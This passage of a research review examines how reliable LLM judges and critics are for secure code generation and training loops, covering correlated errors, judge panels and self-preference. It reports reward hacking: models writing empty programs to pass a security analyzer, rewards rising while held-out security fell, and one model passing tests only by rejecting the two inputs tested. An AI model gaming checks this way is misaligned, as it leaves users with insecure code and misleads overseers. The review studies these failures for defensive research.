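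| FALCON's crash check and fixed rules | Record of the run | 97.5% | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| FALCON's full verifier, with GPT-5-mini | Record of the run | 98.7% | 0.2% | 2.7% |

All three models judged more accurately from a record of an attack than from source code. To judge source code, a model has to predict what an attacker might send and how the program would respond. A record contains one attack and its result, so the model only has to decide whether that result is a violation.

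The fixed rules were more accurate than any of the models, and adding a model to them raised accuracy by only about a point. Most of FALCON's accuracy therefore comes from execution and human-written rules.

The comparison favours the records somewhat, because CWEval supplied the attacks. In a real loop, a model would choose them, and even a perfect verifier would pass an insecure program if that model never tried an input that exposed the flaw.

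### Shared errors or a weak judge

GPT-5.4-mini wrote the programs in all four loops and was also the judge in the loop that stalled. The stall might reflect a shared blind spot, but using one model for every role evidently doesn't prevent improvement when the evidence comes from running the program. In the FALCON loop, the same model wrote the code, wrote the attacks and judged the records that the rules left undecided, and the number of good programs rose by 30. Whether the marker appears in the output doesn't depend on what the model believes about its code.

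Plain inaccuracy in the judge could explain the stalled loop at least as well as errors it shares with the generator. Suppose 60 of 100 programs are secure. At GPT-5.2's error rates, a judge would flag about 29 of the 40 insecure programs and 30 of the 60 secure ones. If a rewrite were as likely to break a secure program as to repair an insecure one, the number of secure programs would barely change. The judge's verdicts would still show progress, because it would pass some of the rewrites.

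Asking a model to explain and repair the faults it finds, as a loop like this must, can make false alarms more common. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, had five models judge whether programs met their functional requirements. In one collection, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs when it only had to answer yes or no, and 73.2% when it also had to explain a rejection and propose a fix. All five models rejected more correct programs under the longer prompt, in all three collections. The most common reason they gave was faulty logic, often without an example of an input that would fail.

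Accuracy doesn't fully explain the results, because CodeQL was less accurate than any of the model judges, yet its loop gained eight programs. At its error rates, CodeQL would flag about 13 of the 40 insecure programs and 11 of the 60 secure ones, so the share of insecure programs would be only slightly higher among those flagged than in the full set. Its alerts may have been easier to act on because each identifies a specific rule and place in the code. Luck may also explain part of the difference.

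Some evidence weighs against a large shared blind spot. DeepSeek-V4-Flash comes from a different developer than the models that wrote the programs, but when reading source code it missed nearly as many flaws as the two OpenAI judges did. Its advantage was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 of their own programs, each formally proven to contain a vulnerability, and flagged 70. This suggests they often recognized flaws they had just written, but a judge that flagged every program would have scored 89, and the result doesn't include a false-alarm rate.

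None of this rules out correlated errors, because the judges differed in ability as well as model family, and Le and colleagues didn't measure GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy as a judge. Separating the two effects would require every judge to review programs by every model, as in Jin, Zhao and colleagues' test with medical images. Held-out tests would determine the correct verdicts. The results would show whether judges are especially likely to miss flaws in programs written by their own model.

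The repair loop needs a further control. Le and colleagues could replace the judge with an unrelated model that has the same miss rate and false-alarm rate on other models' programs. If the loop then improved, using the same model as generator and judge was probably the problem. If it stalled again, the judge's inaccuracy would be enough to explain the stall.

*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) used a similar grid for functional correctness, with human-written programs as an extra group. But its measure of bias compares only totals, so misses and false alarms can cancel out, as they did for Semgrep. A study of shared blind spots would have to count the misses separately.

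### Security rewards that rise while security falls

Training puts more pressure on a critic than five rounds of repair do. In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a static analyzer to reward secure code, in a method called REAL. In early experiments, a model rewarded only for passing the analyzer learned to write empty programs or comments, which contain no vulnerabilities. In a later run with a small model, 92.7% of programs passed the analyzer but only 7.3% worked.

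Yao and colleagues therefore gave half of the reward for passing functional tests. With this mixed reward, the share of a 7-billion-parameter model's programs that both worked and passed the analyzer rose from 11.0% to 61.6%. When they replaced the analyzer in the reward with executed security tests, the share reached only 31.7%. But the analyzer graded both models, so the comparison favoured the one trained on it.

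Le and colleagues repeated the REAL setup with security tests as the held-out check. They trained 3B and 7B Qwen2.5-Coder models on 655 tasks and tested them on 164 others, with three runs per reward. Half of each reward came from functional tests, and the other half came from SecCodePRM (a learned critic), REAL's analyzer, FALCON, or the average of two of these.

In *SecCodePRM*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2026) trained the learned critic to score each block of a program as it is written, using labels from static analyzers and human experts. They built it on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, so it is related to the models in this experiment. It was 97% accurate on one collection of vulnerable and repaired programs and 72% accurate on another.

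FALCON used a simpler security check in training than in the repair loop. Before training, another model, Qwen3-8B, wrote a fixed set of attack scripts for each task. No model judged the records, and a program lost the security reward only if the crash check or a fixed rule found a violation.

Every reward rose during training, but the shares of working, secure programs on the held-out tasks differed widely.

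| Security reward | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| REAL (static analysis) | 38.75% | 57.13% |
| SecCodePRM (learned) | 29.46% | 54.50% |
| REAL and SecCodePRM | 38.01% | 56.89% |
| FALCON | 49.27% | 68.70% |
| FALCON and REAL | 57.25% | 70.87% |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 51.95% | 77.26% |

When REAL or SecCodePRM was the only reward, the 3B model's held-out score eventually fell while its reward kept rising. This is over-optimization, which also occurs with majority-vote rewards. Shared ancestry can't explain it for REAL, because REAL's critic is an analyzer. SecCodePRM did somewhat worse than REAL at both model sizes, which could be due to its shared ancestry or simply to its being a weaker critic.

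The strength of the optimization pressure probably matters too. When Yu and colleagues used SecCodePRM only to choose among candidate continuations, both security and functional correctness improved on CWEval. Choosing among a few candidates gives a model much less opportunity to exploit a critic's mistakes than training on the critic's scores for 50 passes through the data.

Averaging the two weak rewards did not improve on REAL alone. One plausible reason is that neither reward is based on running the program, and SecCodePRM was trained partly on analyzers' labels, so both may be wrong about the same code. Le and colleagues didn't measure this overlap.

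A working program that passes REAL's analyzer but fails an attack earns the full reward of 1 under REAL alone. Under the average of REAL and FALCON it earns 0.75, so training favours programs that also withstand the attack. The analyzer can also flag a flaw that none of the fixed scripts would trigger, which may be why both combinations did better than FALCON alone.

### A learned reward that penalizes large changes

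A learned reward can also be useful despite many errors. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, trained Qwen3-8B to check a program for a particular CWE. On average across four collections, this critic found 81% of the vulnerable programs, but only 59% of its alerts were correct. If half the programs were vulnerable, it would flag about 56% of the secure ones.

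Wu and colleagues compared each new program with the original model's answer to the same task, to stop the coding model from earning the reward with empty or stripped-down programs. They penalized programs that were more than 50% longer or more than 30% shorter, and rewarded those with a similar structure. Leaving out the length rule reduced security by 5.7 points, almost as much as leaving out the critic's verdict (6.0 points).

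Three coding models were trained and then scored with the vulnerability checker from the CyberSecEval benchmark and with CWEval's tests, which run the generated code. In the last column, a secure program earns credit in proportion to the functional tests it passes.

| Model | Secure by CyberSecEval's checker | Secure by CWEval's tests | Secure by CWEval's tests, weighted by function |
|---|---|---|---|
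| CodeLlama-7B | 64.5% → 73.6% | 23.5% → 24.4% | 19.0% → 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 62.4% → 68.7% | 32.8% → 42.0% | 30.4% → 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.5% → 69.4% | 33.6% → 38.7% | 32.9% → 34.3% |

The gains were modest, and CodeLlama's shrank to one more secure program out of 119 under executed tests. The two Qwen models gained more on those tests, although they belong to the same family as the critic. If shared ancestry were the main obstacle, they would probably have gained less. Three models are too few to settle the question, but here too the critic's general inaccuracy looks like the larger problem.

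### Flaws that no attack reaches

FALCON can detect only the flaws that its attacks trigger. The same model writes the code and the attacks, so if it fails to identify a cache without a size limit as dangerous, it may also omit an attack that fills the cache. This shared blind spot could leave the flaw undetected even if the verdict on each attack is correct.

Le and colleagues tested four attacking models on programs written by GPT-5.4. When asked for 10 to 20 scripts per task, GPT-5.4 triggered a violation on 40.3% of tasks, GPT-5.2 on 38.7%, and two open models on 31.9% and 16.8%. GPT-5.4 was the best attacker of its own programs, so its greater skill outweighed any blind spots it had as both author and attacker. These figures count violations according to FALCON's verifier and don't show how many flaws all four attackers missed.

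GPT-5.4 found violations on only 20.2% of tasks with one script per task, but on 36.1% with 5 to 10, the number used in the repair experiments. With 2 to 5 scripts, telling the attacker to look for the wrong type of weakness reduced its success rate from 26.9% to 16.8%, while naming the right type made almost no difference.

Coverage is a bigger problem in large projects. On 186 tasks that required changes to existing Python projects, FALCON raised the share of GPT-5.4's solutions that met the benchmark's security standard from 20.3% to 25.3%, averaged over three coding agents. About three quarters of its solutions still failed after up to five rounds of attacks and repairs. Three other models gained between 3.2 and 4.8 percentage points.

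Le and colleagues acknowledge that training on fixed scripts also carries the risk that a model may learn to withstand those particular attacks. Rajan gives an example of how this could happen, in which a model had to add an option for rejecting unsafe arguments. The model was trying to pass the tests without solving the task, and its version rejected only the two arguments that the tests tried. Le and colleagues' held-out gains suggest that their models learned something more general, but new attack scripts during training would reduce the risk.

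Le and colleagues were testing their own system, and they compared the four kinds of feedback using only one coding model. The four loops had the same number of rounds but not the same amount of computation, since FALCON could run several attacks on every function in each round. Like FALCON, the held-out tests count a flaw only when some input triggers it during a run, so CodeQL gets no credit for catching a flaw that no test triggers. An independent comparison could add expert review of the final programs, which would show how many flaws both FALCON and the tests had missed.

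## Using a different model, or several, as the critic

When a task has no tests to run and no reference answers, a developer who suspects a shared blind spot can still use another company's model, or a panel of several models, as the critic. This helps only to the extent that the new critic makes mistakes on different items from the generator, and the two models' accuracy scores don't show whether it does.

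### How often two models give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, took multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Helm (71 models) and Hugging Face (349 models). For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same answer on questions both got wrong. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, the answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random errors. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they matched 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random errors.

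Suppose a generator gets 200 questions wrong, and the critic would also get half of those wrong if it answered them itself. If the critic accepts any answer that matches its own, and the two models give the same answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, the critic accepts 60 of the 200 errors. If the models picked their wrong answers at random, it would accept about 33.

Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between them. A developer who used one to critique the other would have had practically the same model in both roles, despite the different suppliers.

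Models from the same company matched more often, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm, after adjusting for other characteristics such as accuracy. By the fitted coefficients, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 5 points more often on Hugging Face and about 13.5 on Helm.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so their similarity score counts only the agreement beyond that:

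κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two independent models would agree if they had the same accuracies as the pair being compared. On questions with four options, it is about 81% when both models are 90% accurate. If the real pair agrees 90% of the time, κ is 0.46. The full version of the score also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models with slightly different probabilities still count as similar even if their top answers differ.

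Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. Faulty answer keys might explain some of it, because two good models that give the same right answer would both be marked wrong. The same problem might affect the results for Rajput and colleagues' critic. Both studies used models from early 2025 or before, so they can't show how similar current models' errors are.

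### What a change of family buys

Gorbett and colleagues measured the benefit of pairing models from different families. They tested 15 open models from five families on five datasets of true and false claims. They read each model's verdict from its internal activity with a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell true claims from false ones. A mass-mean probe uses the difference between the model's average activity on true claims and its average activity on false ones, and a logistic probe fits a logistic regression to the same data.

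| Probe | Pairing | Error correlation | False claims both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean | Different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Logistic | Different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

With both probes, errors were less correlated between models from different families than between models from the same family. Yet joint acceptance of false claims was less than a percentage point lower in mixed pairs with one probe, and half a point higher with the other. The increase came from two families that contained only one model each. Both models were less accurate than average and could appear only in mixed pairs. Without them, the joint acceptance rate with the logistic probe was 8.4% for both kinds of pair. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer's choice of models matters far more than whether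 they share a family.

The benefit is so small because part of the joint error depends only on the two error rates, so lowering the correlation doesn't reduce it. Suppose the generator and the critic each accept 21% of false claims, about the average for the mass-mean probes, with a correlation of 0.36. Both then accept 10.4% of false claims. A replacement critic with the same error rate and a correlation of 0.26 lowers this to 8.7%. But if the replacement accepts 27% of false claims at that lower correlation, the advantage disappears, and if it accepts 30%, joint acceptance is 11.2%, worse than with the original critic.

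In another comparison, they matched probes and text answers from the same models on how often each called a claim true. Pairs of probes jointly accepted 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for pairs of text answers. Almost all of this improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy rather than from diversity, since their errors were at least as correlated as those of the text answers.

### A check that needs no answer key

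Measuring joint error normally requires claims with known answers. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect part of it without them. They pair each claim with its opposite, for example the claim that 61 is less than 72 with the claim that it is more. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so if two models each accept both, they share an error. The share of pairs on which this happens is a lower bound on the rate at which the two models jointly accept false claims.

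Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of the 10, both models also accept the true claim, and the check counts these 6. In the other 4, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. That model's answers are consistent but wrong, and without an answer key they look the same as correct answers.

A shared misconception produces this kind of error. If two models both mistake 61 for the larger number, they will accept that claim, reject its opposite and pass the check. The check mostly catches models that accept claims too readily. With the text answers corrected for that tendency, it found 30% to 78% of the joint errors, depending on the dataset. For probes trained on both claims of each pair, the range was 5% to 77%. The check can find less when a model's answers are more consistent, so a low result for two good models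 is weak reassurance. The guarantee also fails if a badly written pair contains two true claims or two false ones.

Gorbett and colleagues also took the claims that both models accepted and tried to rank them by how likely they were to be false. With logistic probes, ranking the claims by how close the less confident probe came to rejecting them worked better than using a detector trained on labelled examples of shared errors. A truth probe on a single model did better than either. Combining readings from the two models added nothing, so a better critic finds shared errors more effectively than a careful comparison of two weaker ones.

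### Nine judges and about two votes

A panel of judges applies the same idea but costs more. If nine judges each have a better than even chance of being right and their errors are independent, a majority vote is more reliable than any one of them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main task, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people.

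The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, n is 2.18. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes. The table gives the results for 1,000 items from each of four collections, with the accuracy that Kohli's simulations predicted for independent judges.

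| Collection | Effective votes | Best single judge | Panel of nine | Panel if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (choosing an explanation) | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (choosing the better answer) | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

The comparison with the best judge slightly understates the panel's usefulness, because a developer needs labelled data to find out which judge is best. On MNLI, the panel was 4.5 points more accurate than the average judge, so it is a reasonable choice for a developer who can't rank the judges.

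A loop might keep only the items on which all nine judges agree. On MNLI, that would have left 319 of the 1,000 items, and the judges' verdict was wrong on 29 of those (9.1%). Requiring unanimity does filter out errors, since the majority vote over all items was wrong 28% of the time. But if the judges' errors were independent, only about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts would be wrong, so a developer who assumed independence would underestimate the error rate by a factor of several hundred.

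Using judges from different companies gave little protection here either. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the panel's value fell to 1.93 independent votes, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Having the judges reason step by step before answering also made their errors more alike.

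Some of the correlation may come from how Kohli defined an error. Many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, and the judges chose "contradiction" much more often than people did. If all nine apply a stricter sense of the word, they will disagree with the human majority together without having misunderstood anything. But ambiguity can't explain all of the correlation. On items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes, and on RewardBench, which has fixed answers, it was worth fewer than on the ambiguous sentences.

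### Self-preference and its causes

The usual argument for an outside judge is that models favour their own work. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare summaries of news articles, and each model tended to prefer its own. GPT-4 also identified its own summary 73.5% of the time. When Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries better or worse, the models' preference for those summaries tended to rise and fall with recognition. The researchers suspected that recognition causes the preference, but cautioned that the correlation doesn't prove it.

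A model may also prefer its own answer because the answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) compared judges' choices with answer keys and found that when strong models preferred their own answers, those answers were often correct. Self-preference was harmful when the judge's own answer was wrong. Strong models gave fewer wrong answers than weak models, but were more likely to prefer the wrong answers they did give.

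Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control that earlier studies lacked. When a judge failed a problem, they recorded how often it chose its own wrong answer over a better one. They then replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same problem and repeated the comparison. Most judges chose the other model's wrong answer nearly as often. Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. The rest was concentrated in certain models, such as the larger Qwen2.5 models. On competition mathematics, the largest of these gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54.1%, 20 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Only 20 problems qualified for that test.

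This is less reassuring for a data loop than it sounds, because a judge that can't solve a problem, and so accepts anyone's wrong answer to it, leaves as many errors in the data as a judge that favours its own answers. The control also can't distinguish a weak judge from a widely shared misconception, since the other model may have made the same mistake. When Roytburg and colleagues used only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, the results were about the same.

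Researchers still disagree about what explains the remainder. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) attributes self-preference to familiarity. Judges gave higher marks to text they could easily predict (text with low perplexity), whether or not they had written it, and a model's own text usually has low perplexity. But in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges scored identical texts differently depending on whether a label attributed the text to the judge or to another model. Familiarity can't explain that difference, because the words were the same. Both effects may be real, but hiding the author's name removes only the effect of the label.

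Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas", so that passing or failing wasn't a matter of taste. They compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own failures with how often it passed those of unrelated models. On simple instructions, the ratio was slightly above 1 for 11 of 12 judges, but clearly above 1 for only two. On programming tests, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as that of unrelated models. The ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of four difficulty bands, so the difficulty of spotting rare faults in good programs doesn't explain it. Favouritism might, but so might a shared blind spot, because a model that overlooks an unusual input while writing a program may overlook it again while checking.

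Pombal and colleagues also combined five judges from different families by majority vote. This reduced self-preference without eliminating it, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. This was mainly because the panel included good judges, and less because the judges came from different families.

### Judging a partner's own answers

The best evidence for mixed critics comes from *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), in which models judged solutions written by other models. The study tested 37 open models on nine benchmarks, including mathematics, Sudoku and factual questions. Its measure, verifier gain, is the share of correct answers among those the critic accepts, minus the generator's accuracy. For a simple filter, this equals the generation-verification gap.

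Gains were smallest when a model judged its own solutions, somewhat larger when it judged those of another model in its family, and generally largest when it judged those of a model from a different family. As models became better at solving problems, they became more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and others in their family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from models outside it. When the critic and generator came from different families, the critic accepted more wrong answers if its own solutions resembled the generator's. Gains were larger on mathematics and logic than on factual recall.

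Two other explanations probably account for part of the cross-family advantage. The strongest models in the study came from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families, so when they judged models from other families, those models were often weaker and their mistakes easier to catch. Song and colleagues found that, for a given generator, the gap was larger with more capable critics, even within one family. The strong models had also checked some of their work while solving the problems, which left less for them to find on a second look. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in 1% to 2% of those from the two older families.

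A judge that marks only other models' answers can still favour models similar to itself. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% for Llama 3.1 70B. Yet Llama was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on the multiple-choice version (51% compared with 41%). For every judge, models whose errors were more similar to the judge's tended to get higher marks, even after adjusting for accuracy (partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65).

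Goel and colleagues also studied training, which is closer to a data loop. They had small models, already trained on a task, act as supervisors by labeling data for larger ones. On average, training on these labels raised the larger models' accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the supervisors' 79.2%. The larger models gained more on tasks where their initial errors differed from the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy, so a good part of the apparent benefit of dissimilarity came from the supervisor being better at the task.

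The larger models picked up both knowledge and mistakes from the supervisor's labels. They correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right and a model trained on the true answers got wrong. They incorrectly answered 28.1% of the questions that the supervisor got wrong and a model trained on the true answers got right.

These experiments cover only one round of judging or training. The measurements by Kim, Kohli and Gorbett and their colleagues don't cover even that, since they use questions and claims that neither model wrote. A generator's own answer comes with an argument, which may lead a critic to accept a claim it would otherwise have rejected. Gorbett and colleagues expect that errors may be more correlated in that setting, but they did not test this.

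A different critic may become less useful over repeated rounds of training, because the generator can learn the errors that the critic misses. Suppose a generator makes 300 errors and would miss 150 of them as its own critic, while an unrelated critic would miss 60. If every rejected answer is eventually replaced with a correct one, the loop with the unrelated critic ends with 60 errors and the loop with the generator as critic ends with 150. But as in the earlier revision example, each critic now accepts every answer, so the data looks perfect in both loops. If the developers then train the generator on the answers from the mixed loop, it learns the 60 errors as correct. In the linear-regression model of Yi, Liu and colleagues, the generator's estimate converges on the critic's, so two models that started with different errors would end up with the same ones. None of these studies measured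 the error correlation of a mixed pair over several rounds of training, so how quickly this happens in language models is unknown.
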